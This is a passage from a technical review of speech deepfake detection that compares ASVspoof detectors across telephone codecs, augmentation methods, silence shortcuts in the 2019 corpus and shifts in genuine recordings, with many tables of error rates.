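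Dar and Ross suggest another cause, that detectors learn to associate particular voices with the genuine or the spoofed class. They add a term to a detector's score that reflects similarity to other speakers, and measure how much the result varies. On the 2019 test, the median variation for AASIST was 29 times larger for misclassified utterances than for correct ones. But as Dar and Ross acknowledge, the added term changes the result most when the detector is already undecided, which is also when mistakes are likely. Unfamiliar voices also can't explain the difference between the 2019 and 2021 tests, because the 2021 speakers all come from the 2019 evaluation partition.

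### Bandwidth or bit rate

The following table gives EERs in percent. Within a column, differences between conditions come from the channel. The last two columns show results for simple classifiers from the 2026 paper. One uses 36 measurements per utterance, such as pitch, energy and spectral shape. The other uses four, all of which describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract.

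| Condition | AASIST, 2022 run | AASIST, 2026 run | 36 measurements | 4 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, no codec | 6.36 | 23.7 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| C2, A-law, 8 kHz | 6.76 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| C3, public phone network, 8 kHz | 15.64 | 46.7 | 31.1 | 21.6 |
| C4, G.722, 16 kHz | 7.85 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| C5, mu-law, 8 kHz | 6.37 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| C6, GSM, 8 kHz | 10.40 | 35.8 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
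| C7, Opus, 16 kHz | 12.39 | 36.8 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| All conditions | 11.47 | 30.7 | 23.5 | 22.9 |

The two AASIST runs have very different error rates, but nearly the same channels are hardest in both. Mu-law and A-law barely raised the error in either run, although these codecs remove everything above 4 kHz. GSM and Opus, at 13 and about 16 kbit/s, raised it much more, even though Opus keeps the full frequency range. A low bit rate therefore harms AASIST's accuracy more than a narrow band does. The classifier with 36 measurements was affected more by the narrow band, with an EER between 18.0% and 20.8% on the three wideband conditions and between 24.1% and 31.1% on the four narrowband ones.

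Liu and colleagues found in *ASVspoof 2021* that the ten best competition entries did better on wideband speech than on narrowband speech. Among the narrowband conditions, they did worst on GSM and the public telephone network. Many detectors depend on high frequencies, but not all do. Each design relies on its own set of traces, and the channel determines which of them survive.

The phone network, C3, is the hardest condition for both AASIST runs and in the 36 measurements. The 2026 run had an error rate of 46.7% on C3, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

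The channel has little effect on the classifier with four measurements, whose EER stays between 21.6% and 25.0%. In the training data, the average frequency of the first formant was 666 Hz for genuine speech and 553 Hz for fakes, both well inside the telephone band. For most of the four measurements, streaming codecs such as mp3 and AAC shifted the average by only 1–10% of the gap between the classes, whereas telephone coding with G.711 shifted it by 13–51%. Resampling to 8 kHz and back shifted the first formant's average by about 29% of the gap, even though the formant lies far below 4 kHz. This is probably because the program that estimates the formants analyses the spectrum up to 5.5 kHz, and resampling removes the part above 4 kHz. An error rate above 20% is too high for a detector on its own, and the paper proposes the measurements as supporting evidence for a human examiner.

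### Training on altered speech

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training utterances with their labels unchanged. If the training data includes the same genuine voice filtered through ten devices, the detector is less likely to use the device as a cue. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of augmentation with ResNet-OC, training each on the clean speech and copies filtered through ten of the 12 devices.

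Plain augmentation leaves the network unchanged. The network has one part that condenses an utterance into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and another that turns the embedding into a score.

Multi-task training adds a channel classifier that predicts the device from the embedding. Training minimises L_spoof + λ·L_channel, where L_spoof is the penalty for misclassifying speech as genuine or spoofed, L_channel is the penalty for predicting the wrong device, and λ is the weight of the second task. The embedding therefore has to keep information about the device.

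Adversarial training uses the same classifier but reverses its effect on the embedding network. The classifier is still trained to identify the device, while the embedding network is trained to minimise L_spoof − λ·L_channel, which falls as the classifier's loss rises. A gradient reversal layer allows both to be trained in a single pass by flipping the sign of the correction signals that pass backwards from the channel classifier to the embedding network. Ideally, the embedding ends up with no information about the device.

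| Test speech | No augmentation | Plain augmentation | Multi-task | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.29 | 2.92 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Ten devices used in training, average | 38.14 | 4.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Held-out device 11 | 54.98 | 3.58 | 4.59 | 3.78 |
| Held-out device 12 | 49.17 | 4.41 | 7.08 | 6.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training on the altered copies. Training the network to keep information about the device and training it to discard that information gave EERs within 0.4 points of each other on the ten familiar devices, and neither was much better than plain augmentation. On the two unfamiliar devices, plain augmentation did best, though two devices are too few for a firm ranking. All three methods raised the error rate on clean speech, so anyone choosing by the clean test alone would have rejected them. The same training also lowered error rates on two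 other corpora, but they remained far higher than on this one.

### RawBoost

Augmentation with recorded device responses or codec software prepares a detector for the channels that somebody collected. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, instead distort the waveform at random, without any recordings or codecs. Their method can apply three kinds of distortion:

- **Filtering with overtones.** The program cuts random notches into the spectrum and adds filtered powers of the signal up to the fifth, which produces overtones. The formula has the same form as the loudspeaker model in the physical access corpus.
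- **Impulsive noise.** It changes up to 10% of the samples, chosen at random, by amounts proportional to their own size, as clipping or a faulty amplifier might.
- **Steady noise.** It adds noise with a random spectrum at 10 to 40 decibels below the speech.

The augmentation program draws new settings for each utterance during training, so the corpus does not grow. The team chose the parameter ranges using only the 2019 training and development speech. On the 2021 calls, RawNet2 had an EER of 9.50% without augmentation, 7.22% with filtering, 6.09% with impulsive noise and 5.31% with both in sequence. Adding steady noise as well did not lower the EER further (5.39%), which is unsurprising because the calls have no background noise. Another team's RawNet2, trained with actual codecs, had an EER of 6.36%.

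Augmentation with distortions that do not resemble the channel can make a detector worse than no augmentation. In the same comparison, adding noise with a different toolkit, WavAugment, raised the EER to 13.38%, and combining the noise with changes in pitch and room echo raised it to 15.66%.

In experiments that trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found RawBoost the most effective of the augmentation methods it tested, although even plain white noise helped. The paper applied RawBoost to only 75% of the training utterances to avoid losing accuracy on clean speech.

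### Pre-trained front ends

The largest improvement on the 2021 calls came from combining RawBoost with a network pretrained on a large amount of speech. In 2022, Tak and colleagues replaced the first layer of AASIST with XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0, and fine-tuned the whole network on the clean 2019 training partition. They also added an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each frequency and moment. They trained each version three times. The table gives, in percent, the best run's EER, the average EER of all three runs, and the best run's EER on two of the conditions.

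| First layer | Additions | All conditions, best run | All conditions, average | C1, no codec | C3, phone network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 11.47 | 11.95 | 6.36 | 15.64 |
| Original | attention | 8.73 | 11.61 | 2.36 | 16.72 |
| Original | attention, RawBoost | 7.65 | 7.87 | 3.75 | 6.87 |
| XLS-R | none | 6.15 | 6.46 | 2.06 | 19.09 |
| XLS-R | attention | 4.48 | 6.15 | 0.26 | 7.84 |
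| XLS-R | attention, RawBoost | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

XLS-R alone almost halved the overall EER but did worse than the original first layer on the phone network. Its training on many languages and microphones did not protect it against an unknown chain of codecs. Adding RawBoost lowered the EER on the phone network to 0.56%. RawBoost did not improve the results of either first layer on C1, the condition without a codec. It helped only in the coded conditions, as one would expect if it teaches the detector to tolerate the channel.

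The attention layer looks much more useful in the best runs than in the averages, where it accounts for only about 0.3 points. RawBoost's effect is much larger than the variation between runs.

A channel can also shift all the scores, genuine and fake together. With the original first layer and RawBoost, the EER was between 3.75% and 7.08% on the seven separate conditions, but 7.65% on all of them combined, because one threshold was used for every channel and the best threshold differs between them.

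Tak and colleagues point out that their results can't be compared fairly with competition entries, because the competition rules forbade outside speech. They also used a different RawBoost recipe for each test. On the 2021 deepfake test, the recipe with steady noise gave an EER of 2.85%, while the one with filtering and impulsive noise, which had worked on calls, gave 6.64%. A bank whose callers use both ordinary phones and messaging apps would have to choose one recipe or mix them.

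### Newer remedies

Abdullah and colleagues (October 2026) explicitly train their model to be insensitive to compression. Their method, PCL-NET, runs each training utterance through XLS-R twice, once in its original form and once after a neural codec. It adds the average difference between the two embeddings, weighted by 0.7, to the usual classification loss. Plain augmentation only trains a model to give both versions the same label, while this added term also trains it to give them nearly the same embedding.

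On the 2019 evaluation partition, a version trained with all seven neural codecs lowered the EER at 12 kbit/s from 7.97% to 3.14%. That test used mp3, AAC and Opus, none of which were used in training, so part of the benefit carries over to new codecs. The average EER over the seven neural codecs fell less, from 6.92% to 5.15%. The EER rose from 0.34% to 1.13% on uncompressed speech, and from 8.28% to 18.04% on uncompressed internet recordings. Training with one neural codec, BigCodec, produced nearly the same average (5.19%) and a lower EER on uncompressed 2019 speech (0.14%), so training with more codecs did not help in every respect.

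Kim and colleagues (September 2026) change the codec instead of the detector. They insert small trainable layers into DAC, adding 1.75% to its size, and train them to help AASIST classify decoded speech correctly. At 0.5 kbit/s, AASIST's EER fell from 63.47% to 13.66%, and RawNet2's from 25.74% to 13.20%, although the training did not use RawNet2. Sound quality was about the same as in a version trained only for sound quality. The method could help a company that runs its own messaging or conferencing service. It is little use to a bank, which cannot choose its callers' codecs, and an attacker can use an ordinary codec.

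### Why the 2021 organisers were optimistic

Liu and colleagues conclude that transmission over real telephone systems only modestly degrades detection. The best competition entry had an EER of 1.32% on the calls, and its combined detection cost with the speaker verifier was close to the minimum possible with a perfect detector.

This conclusion is consistent with the much higher EERs reported above because it concerns systems built for the purpose. The five best entries all used augmentation, and the winner trained on speech that had passed through transmission codecs. Most of the five also combined several detectors. The organisers' best baseline, trained on clean speech, had an EER of 0.55% on the 2019 development partition and 9.26% on the calls.

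Even among the ten best entries, the median t-DCF for the voice conversion attack A18 rose from about 0.4 without a codec to about 0.7 with GSM and over 0.8 on the public phone network. A18 was already difficult to detect on clean speech. A good average over all fakes is little evidence that a system can detect an attack like this.

### Low error on simulated codecs, high error on calls

Augmentation can also produce a low error rate that does not carry over, as with the 0.88% that rose to 37.56% on the 2021 calls. Other results from Arora and colleagues help narrow down the cause. All figures below are EERs in percent.

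| Training speech | Input | Simulated codecs | 2021 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | full length | 4.34 | 38.47 |
| 16 codec settings | full length | 0.88 | 37.56 |
| 45 codec settings | full length | 1.08 | 38.35 |
| Clean | one second | 26.65 | 33.36 |
| 16 codec settings | one second | 20.32 | 22.74 |
| 45 codec settings | one second | 21.70 | 23.86 |

With full-length input, training on codecs removed most of the errors on simulated codecs but almost none of those on the calls. There are several possible explanations, but none has been established.

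Any effects of real networks that the simulator omits, such as encoding the speech several times, are unlikely to be the main reason for the 38% EER. AASIST and the organisers' best baseline had EERs of about 9% to 11% on the same calls without any codec training.

Over-fitting to whole utterances is a more plausible cause, and Arora and colleagues favour it. With one-second input, the EERs on simulated codecs and on calls differ by only about two points. The full-length detector may have relied on a property of the whole 2019 file, such as its length or the placement of its pauses, that differs in the new utterances. The simulated codecs would have preserved such a cue, because they alter the sound but not the timing. This explanation is still a guess, and the one-second detector's gap is small only because it performs poorly on both tests.

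How the team grouped the training files may also have contributed. In one variant, every batch contained equal numbers of genuine and fake files, matched by codec. The EER on simulated codecs then rose from 0.88% to 27.56%, while the EER on calls fell from 37.56% to 28.78%. The 0.88% therefore depended on something in the random batches. With full-length input, the amount of repetition in each file depends on the longest file in its batch, which could have given the network an accidental cue.

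An EER for the uncoded condition, C1, would help decide between these explanations. If the detector also failed on C1, the problem would be what it had learned from the 2019 files, and better codec simulation would not fix it.

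## Silence and other cues left by the way the corpus was made

Genuine recordings in the logical access (LA) half of ASVspoof 2019 start with a long silence, and most fakes do not. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured a median of 0.77 seconds of silence at the start of genuine evaluation files and 0.05 seconds at the start of fakes. A detector can therefore score well partly by measuring this silence. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it separates the classes in one corpus but has no lasting connection with spoofing, since anyone can add a second of silence to a fake.

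### Where the difference comes from

The VCTK recordings have silence before and after the speech. Voice conversion starts from a recording of a person and mostly keeps its timing. A06 and A19 convert only the parts that contain speech and leave the rest unchanged. Text-to-speech starts from written words, which don't specify any silence before the first one. Developers also usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech systems, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021, *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*).

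Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, divided each utterance into frames of 10 milliseconds and calculated

P = (frames without speech) ÷ (all frames)

P averages about 0.4 for genuine speech. Using P as the detection score gave an EER of 18.2% on the evaluation partition. The EER was between 0.20% and 7.89% on the ten generators that start from text (A07 to A16), but 46% to 47%, close to guessing, on the three that convert a human recording (A17 to A19). On A10, whose speech listeners could hardly tell from the real customer's, P had an EER of 0.39%, compared with 15.16% for the baseline B01.

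Müller and colleagues used a small neural network whose only input was the length of the silence before the first sound. Its EER was 31.09% on the development partition and 15.12% on the evaluation partition, which has more generators that can be detected from this silence. The shortcut therefore works better on the partition that researchers use to measure performance on new attacks.

### What detectors lose without the silence

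The cue matters only if detectors use it. Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes speech frame by frame, on the original files. Its EER was 7.35% on the original evaluation files and 35.32% on the same files with the silence trimmed from both ends.

That network had not been trained on trimmed files, which could account for some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore also retrained their detectors. They removed every frame without speech, including the pauses between words, first from the test files alone and then from the training files as well. The table gives EERs in percent for AASIST, with the EER of P alone for comparison.

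| Fakes | P alone | Original files | No silence in test | No silence in training or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A07, text-to-speech | 0.20 | 0.91 | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| A09, text-to-speech | 2.60 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| A10, text-to-speech | 0.39 | 1.24 | 51.3 | 45.6 |
| A17, voice conversion | 47.3 | 1.69 | 5.49 | 1.87 |
| A19, voice conversion | 46.1 | 0.67 | 2.71 | 1.14 |
| All development (A01 to A06) | 31.68 | 0.47 | 5.45 | 1.34 |
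| All evaluation (A07 to A19) | 18.2 | 1.59 | 23.8 | 21.0 |

Retraining restored most of AASIST's accuracy on the six generators it had trained on, but not on the new ones. Part of its apparent ability to recognise new generators therefore came from detecting one flaw that most text-to-speech systems in the corpus share. This may help explain why the best entries in the 2019 competition did about as well on new generators as on known ones but struggled with A17, which keeps the silence of its source. That is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues tested other detectors.

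The 21.0% probably overstates the problem. Cutting out every pause joins sounds that were never adjacent and discards whatever legitimate evidence the silence held. The result also depends on the frame length of the cutting tool. SENet, another retrained detector, had an EER of 20.11% with 10-millisecond frames and 8.73% with 30-millisecond frames, which leave more silence in place.

Elabid and Arar used a gentler method. They trimmed only the two ends of each file, removing frames more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest one. Their detector is a small classifier on top of WavLM, a pretrained speech network that they left unchanged. These are its EERs in percent when the classifier uses the fourth of WavLM's 12 layers:

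| Training files | Original test files | Trimmed test files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 | 7.75 |
| Trimmed | 5.37 | 5.99 |

The classifier trained on original files depends on the silence, while the one trained on trimmed files does about equally well with and without it. The EER of the classifier trained on trimmed files is still about four times the original 1.48%. Across six versions of the classifier, trimming both training and test files raised the EER on attack A10 by 17 to 24 percentage points and lowered it on attack A17 by about one point.

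Some of the cue remained even after trimming, because a faint sound before a pause can stop the trimming early. A classifier given only measurements of the leftover silence had an EER of 33% to 36%. Stricter thresholds raised the detectors' EERs further but may also have cut quiet speech and breaths, so the corpus has no single "silence-free" error rate.

### The hidden subsets of the 2021 competition

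In each of the three tasks of the 2021 competition, the organisers tested the entries for this dependence on a hidden subset with the non-speech removed. In the LA and deepfake (DF) tasks, the EERs of the best systems rose from below 10% to above 20%. The DF comparison covers only speech from the 2019 corpus. Text-to-speech fakes became much harder to detect, while voice conversion fakes were less affected.

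Liu and colleagues then removed only part of the non-speech and tested the four official baselines: B01, B02, and the neural networks B03 and B04. The table lists their EERs on the LA task in percent.

| Test speech | B01 | B02 | B03 | B04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With all non-speech | 15.62 | 19.30 | 9.26 | 9.50 |
| Without pauses between words | 14.84 | 19.17 | 8.82 | 7.80 |
| Without silence at the ends | 34.48 | 33.68 | 34.02 | 35.00 |
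| Without any non-speech | 34.39 | 33.57 | 35.10 | 37.97 |

Removing the pauses between words slightly lowered every EER, but removing the silence at the ends brought the EERs of all four baselines to about 34%, whatever their design.

In the physical access task, replaying a recording does not change its length, and the organisers had also shortened end silences of more than 0.3 seconds. Removing non-speech still raised the EERs of B01 and B02 by about seven points, so the detectors must have used what the silence contained, such as the room's background noise.

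### Why degraded versions keep the shortcut

Codecs barely affect timing, so the silence cue survives them. Müller and colleagues' network, which takes a single number as input, had EERs of 19.93% on the phone calls of the 2021 competition and 17.42% on its compressed files, not much worse than the 15.12% on clean speech. AASIST's EER on the calls rose from 7.52% to 28.66% when Zhang and colleagues cut out the silence.

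The error rate on a degraded version shows how much the channel harms a detector that can still use the silence. If the detector's score depends partly on silence, the same channel would do more harm on calls where silence is unrelated to the label, so even the higher EER may be optimistic. The organisers' conclusion that phone transmission only modestly degrades detection is likewise limited to calls in which genuine speakers start after a long pause and synthetic voices start almost at once. On a real call to a bank, the silence before a sentence depends partly on where the software cuts the recording.

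Versions made by passing the 2019 files through simulated devices or codecs share this weakness. Loud background noise, as in the noisiest copies in the Laundering Database, probably hides the silence to some extent.

Silence does not explain every failure on the 2021 calls. On those calls, the detector that Arora and colleagues trained on simulated codecs had almost twice the EER of a method that uses only the duration of the silence. If the detector had relied mainly on that duration, it should have done better, unless phone noise disrupted its measurement.

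### What the silence contains

Recorded silence contains faint background noise, traces of the microphone and sometimes a breath. Müller and colleagues argue that a speech generator is unlikely to imitate these perfectly, so a detector may legitimately use them. They object only to the uneven length of the silences. Liu and colleagues agree.

Zhang and colleagues found that the content of the silence is informative. They blanked out all the speech and trained detectors on the silence that remained. SENet had an EER of 6.24% on the evaluation partition, lower than the 8.09% of the baseline B02 on complete utterances. On A18, a voice conversion system, SENet's EER was 6.22%, whereas using the proportion of silence alone gave an EER of 46.3%. The silence in converted speech must therefore differ from genuine silence in more than its amount. They also compared spectrograms and found that converted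 speech from one family of vocoders kept the breathing but lacked small sounds such as the lips touching.

An attacker can remove this evidence or paste something over it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added silence to both ends of the fakes and left the genuine speech and the detectors unchanged. The table gives EERs in percent on the evaluation partition.

| Added to the fakes | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
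|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14 | 6.76 | 1.59 |
| Silence from other fakes | 2.65 | 5.14 | 10.13 |
| Faint white noise | 2.90 | 9.30 | 12.59 |
| Silence from genuine recordings | 23.05 | 25.37 | 15.88 |

White noise, which an attacker can easily generate, increased AASIST's EER eightfold but hardly affected SENet. SENet seems to respond to what the silence contains, while AASIST responds more to whether there is any silence. Genuine silence degraded all three systems the most, but it came from the training partition and was therefore recorded in the same chamber as the genuine test speech. An attacker who used silence recorded in another room might be less successful.

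Discontinuous transmission also weakens this evidence for honest callers, because artificial noise replaces the room tone in their pauses.

### Bit rate and loudness

Borzì, Giudice and colleagues looked for simpler cues in the 2019 LA files in *Is synthetic voice detection research going into the right direction?* Of the 12,483 genuine files, 516 have a bit rate above 160,000 bits per second. Among the fakes, 4,883 of the 4,914 files from A13 exceed that rate, as do 4,810 from A10 and 3,689 from A15. A rule that flags every file above this rate would catch over 99% of A13's fakes and wrongly flag about 4% of genuine files.

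The bit rate probably reflects how much silence a file contains. The corpus uses FLAC, a lossless format that needs fewer bits for quiet passages, so a file with long silences has a lower bit rate. The six generators for which Borzì and colleagues found the bit rate most useful for detection all start from text.

Loudness is a separate cue. About three quarters of A09's fakes fall below an energy level that all but 717 of the genuine files exceed. Setting every file to the same energy level would remove this difference.

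The overall result of Borzì and colleagues is much weaker than these examples. Their best simple classifier labelled 89.7% of files correctly, but 89.7% of the files in the evaluation partition are fake, so a program that called every file fake would do as well. They computed their reported "EER" of 5% by dividing each kind of error by the total number of files, instead of the number in its own class, and averaging the two, so it is not an equal error rate. The thresholds for single generators are better evidence of flaws in the corpus.

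### How newer corpora and studies deal with it

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed non-speech and evened out the energy in the evaluation data but not in the training data. A detector can therefore still learn to rely on these cues during training, though they help it little in the test.

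They also tested how much a detector built on XLS-R depends on silence. They trained one version on the 2019 corpus with RawBoost distortion and another with a mixture of alterations that included trimming. Then they added four seconds of digital silence to the start of every fake and, with each detector's threshold fixed, measured the change in detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates. It rose more than 60-fold for the RawBoost version and by about half for the version trained with trimming.

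The relative figures exaggerate the contrast because the RawBoost version started from a cost of only 0.004. The attack raised its cost to about 0.26, and raised that of the version trained with trimming from 0.203 to about 0.30. Trimming made the detector much less dependent on silence, but the detector did slightly worse under attack and far worse without one. It did better when silence also preceded genuine speech, at about 0.18 against 0.26. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy substantially worsens performance. Their mixture also included noise, echo and codecs, so trimming may not explain the whole loss.

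Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to the RawBoost version reduced its cost under attack to about 0.10. Rubio and colleagues reasonably conclude that more data does not solve the problem if it carries the same bias, though the extra data did help here.

For comparison, they measured how GSM coding affected the same two detectors. It raised the cost by 81% for the RawBoost version and 68% for the other. They take this similar harm to both as a sign of ordinary dataset shift, because a shortcut mainly harms the detectors that learned it.

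Other recent studies, including the work on probing-guided layer selection, trim silence before training. Elabid and Arar recommend reporting results both with and without trimming, because the choice can change which design looks best. WavLM's third layer performed best on the original development files, and its fifth layer performed best on the trimmed files.

They also found that the cue is reversed in In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures from the internet. The median silence at the start is 0.00 seconds for genuine speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes. Trimming both training and test files lowered the EER on this collection from 18.26% to 15.08% for the fourth layer, but the 95% confidence interval for the change just includes zero.

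Silence can also distinguish genuine speech in one corpus from genuine speech in another. Liu and colleagues used the proportion of non-speech to separate genuine utterances in the 2019 corpus from those in the Voice Conversion Challenges, with EERs of 11.90% for the 2018 challenge and 14.00% for the 2020 one. They suspect that detectors trained on the 2019 corpus partly learned to treat its pattern of silence as a sign of genuine speech. Such detectors would tend to reject genuine recordings with shorter silences.

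## What happens when the genuine speech comes from other recordings

The genuine speech in the 2019 logical access (LA) training data comes from 20 people reading sentences in one chamber. A detector trained on it can learn the sound of that room, microphone and reading style as well as the sound of human speech. The data provides no way to separate these, because they occur together in every genuine example. When people record themselves elsewhere, some detectors reject many of the recordings while still scoring the fakes correctly.

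### Why an unfamiliar recording can score like a fake

Suppose a detector gives an utterance two points for having no trace of a generator, and up to two more for resembling the 2019 recordings in its pauses, room tone and spectral balance. Fakes built from VCTK speech keep a little of that resemblance. These average scores are invented:

| Utterance | No generator trace | Resembles 2019 recordings | Score |
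|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, VCTK | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Genuine, recorded elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fake, built from VCTK | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake, built from other speech | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, genuine VCTK speech scores three points higher than the VCTK fakes, while genuine speech from other recordings scores only one point higher. Individual scores vary around these averages, so a smaller gap means more overlap and more errors. The fakes' scores barely change because they were already low.

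The detector in *When Normality Shifts* shows this effect in its purest form, because it trains on genuine speech alone. It summarises an utterance as a list of numbers z and measures the distance

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average for the genuine training speech and Σ describes how that speech varies. Any departure increases d, whether it comes from a vocoder or a cheap microphone. With a threshold meant to reject 1% of genuine speech, the detector rejected 0.61% of the genuine utterances in the 2019 evaluation partition and 20.23% of those in the 2021 deepfake (DF) set. New generators cannot affect that figure, which counts only genuine files. Compression explains little of it either, as the rate was still 18.50% on high-bit-rate ogg files. A detector that also trains on fakes has some information about which departures matter, so it should suffer less.

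Processing genuine speech with software can also make it unfamiliar to a detector. In *AUDDT* (2025), a benchmark toolkit, a detector labelled 82% of genuine utterances as fake after speech enhancement programs had processed them.

### Testing on speech from 2015 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues, who created LA-Sim, trained three detectors on the 2019 LA training partition and tested them on the ASVspoof 2015 evaluation set and on data from the 2020 Voice Conversion Challenge (VCC). In the VCC data, the genuine speech is what the organisers gave the teams, and the fakes are the teams' conversions. Unlike the 2019 corpus, the VCC data contains several languages. The table gives EERs in percent.

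| Test speech | LCNN | ResNet | ResNet-OC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 3.25 | 5.23 | 2.29 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 24.55 | 37.11 | 26.30 |
| VCC 2020 | 33.78 | 36.09 | 41.66 |

The 2015 fakes are older than the ones in the training data, so advances in speech synthesis cannot explain an EER of 26.30%. The team also plotted ResNet-OC's scores for each class. Most fakes in all three corpora correctly scored low, but the scores of genuine speech fell sharply on the 2015 and 2020 corpora. ResNet-OC may be especially prone to this drop because of its one-class training objective.

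The team suspected the recording channel because the average spectra of the corpora differed. That is only a correlation, but retraining ResNet-OC on copies of the 2019 speech filtered through ten simulated devices provided a more direct test:

| Test speech | Clean training | Plain augmentation | Multi-task | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 2.29 | 2.92 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
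| ASVspoof 2015 | 26.30 | 16.25 | 22.10 | 14.38 |
| VCC 2020 | 41.66 | 30.51 | 28.85 | 27.07 |

Gradient reversal, which trains the network to discard information about the device, worked best on both outside corpora. It closed about half of the gap between the 2019 and 2015 results and about 40% of the gap to VCC 2020. The scores of the genuine 2015 and 2020 speech, which had dropped, rose again, while those of the fakes hardly changed. This is good evidence that the channel caused part of the loss.

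An EER of 27.07% is still very high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other languages in VCC 2020, or more difficult attacks, may account for the remaining gap. Simulated device responses also leave out rooms, speaking styles and the length of pauses, so the gap does not have to come from the fakes.

### Swapping one class at a time in the 2021 deepfake task

In the 2021 DF task, competitors could check their entries during development on a "progress" subset drawn from the 2019 corpus, where 23 of 33 entries had EERs below 10% and the best was below 1%. On the evaluation subset, which adds genuine and fake speech from the 2018 and 2020 VCCs, every entry had an EER above 15%.

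In *ASVspoof 2021*, Liu and colleagues recomputed the EERs with genuine speech from one source and fakes from another. The table gives the EERs, in percent, for the five best entries and the best baseline, B04, with all types of compression pooled. Column headings give the source of the genuine speech first, then that of the fakes, and "VCC" alone means both years together.

| System | 2019 against 2019 | 2019 against VCC | 2019 against all | VCC 2018 against all | VCC 2020 against all | All against all |
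|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T23 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 23.39 | 16.98 | 15.63 |
| T20 | 2.41 | 1.98 | 2.05 | 27.64 | 19.77 | 16.04 |
| T08 | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 31.03 | 21.55 | 18.29 |
| T06 | 8.82 | 5.83 | 6.32 | 30.87 | 22.88 | 19.01 |
| T22 | 2.76 | 1.93 | 2.11 | 29.81 | 25.00 | 19.22 |
| B04 | 6.21 | 3.09 | 3.56 | 34.44 | 31.48 | 22.38 |

**Both classes from 2019.** T23's EER of 0.33% is the reference point, with familiar recording conditions and generators from the 2019 corpus.

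Replacing the 2019 fakes with VCC fakes, while keeping the same genuine speech, raises T23's EER to 0.60%. The EER falls for the other five systems, by half for B04. If the new generators had been the main difficulty, the EERs should have risen steeply.

Against the full set of fakes, T23 has an EER of 0.55% when the genuine speech comes from ASVspoof 2019 and 23.39% when it comes from VCC 2018. The fakes are identical in both tests, so the 22.84-point increase must come from the genuine recordings. All six systems show the same pattern.

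The score plots are consistent with this. In uncompressed files, the fakes from the three sources had similar score distributions, while genuine VCC speech scored consistently lower than genuine 2019 speech. Zhang and colleagues saw the same shift in a different detector.

One pairing is missing from the table, namely genuine VCC speech against the 2019 fakes alone. *TwinD* (2026), a paper on fake faces, explains why this matters. It splits a detector's loss on new data into a "real part" and a "fake part" by swapping one class at a time, and averages over both orders, because the effect of swapping the genuine class can depend on which fakes are in the test. The split works for EERs too. With X for the missing figure, the real part of T23's total increase of 23.06 points is

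½ · (23.39 − 0.55) + ½ · (X − 0.33)

Even if X were 0.33%, meaning that genuine VCC speech was no harder to tell from 2019 fakes than genuine 2019 speech, the real part would be 11.4 points, half of the total. The score plots make such a low X implausible, so the true share is probably much larger.

However, the results do not show that the detectors recognised the new generators. In the invented example, a fake built from other speech scores below a VCTK fake only because it does not resemble the 2019 recordings. VCC fakes could have low scores for the same reason, and the silence in the files suggests that some do. Liu and colleagues used the proportion of silence in uncompressed files as the only detection score. With 2019 genuine speech, its EER was 24.98% against 2019 fakes but 9.19% against VCC fakes. With genuine speech from VCC 2018 and 2020 against all fakes, the EERs were 44.17%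 and 51.14% respectively, close to guessing. A score with no information about generators therefore reproduces much of the pattern in the table.

The type of generator also matters once the genuine speech is unfamiliar. Within the VCC data, fakes from neural vocoders had higher EERs than fakes from older vocoders or from joined pieces of recordings, with every codec. *When Normality Shifts* found that the EER of its detector ranged from 10.70% to 51.74% across the 110 generators in the DF set, but only from about 20% to 23% across codecs. The hardest generator to detect was A19, from the 2019 corpus.

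Pretrained networks have since greatly reduced the DF error rates. Tak and colleagues got 7.69% in their best run with XLS-R alone, half of T23's EER, and 2.85% after adding an attention layer and RawBoost. *Fine-Grained Frame Modeling in Multi-head Self-Attention for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists two more recent detectors at 1.88% and 2.25%. All these detectors trained on the same 20 genuine speakers from 2019, but XLS-R had already been pretrained on a wide variety of real recordings. This fits the idea that a narrow sample of genuine speech was the problem in 2021, though pretraining may also help with the fakes.

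### Harder or different

Many researchers attribute detectors' poor generalisation to the fake speech. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review, calls generalisation to unseen generation methods the hardest problem in the field. One version of this view is that some test sets are harder because better generators leave fewer traces for any detector to find.

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, devised a way to check. Write A→B for the EER of a detector trained on corpus A and tested on corpus B. Then

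(2019→new) − (2019→2019) = hardness + difference

hardness = (new→new) − (2019→2019)

difference = (2019→new) − (new→new)

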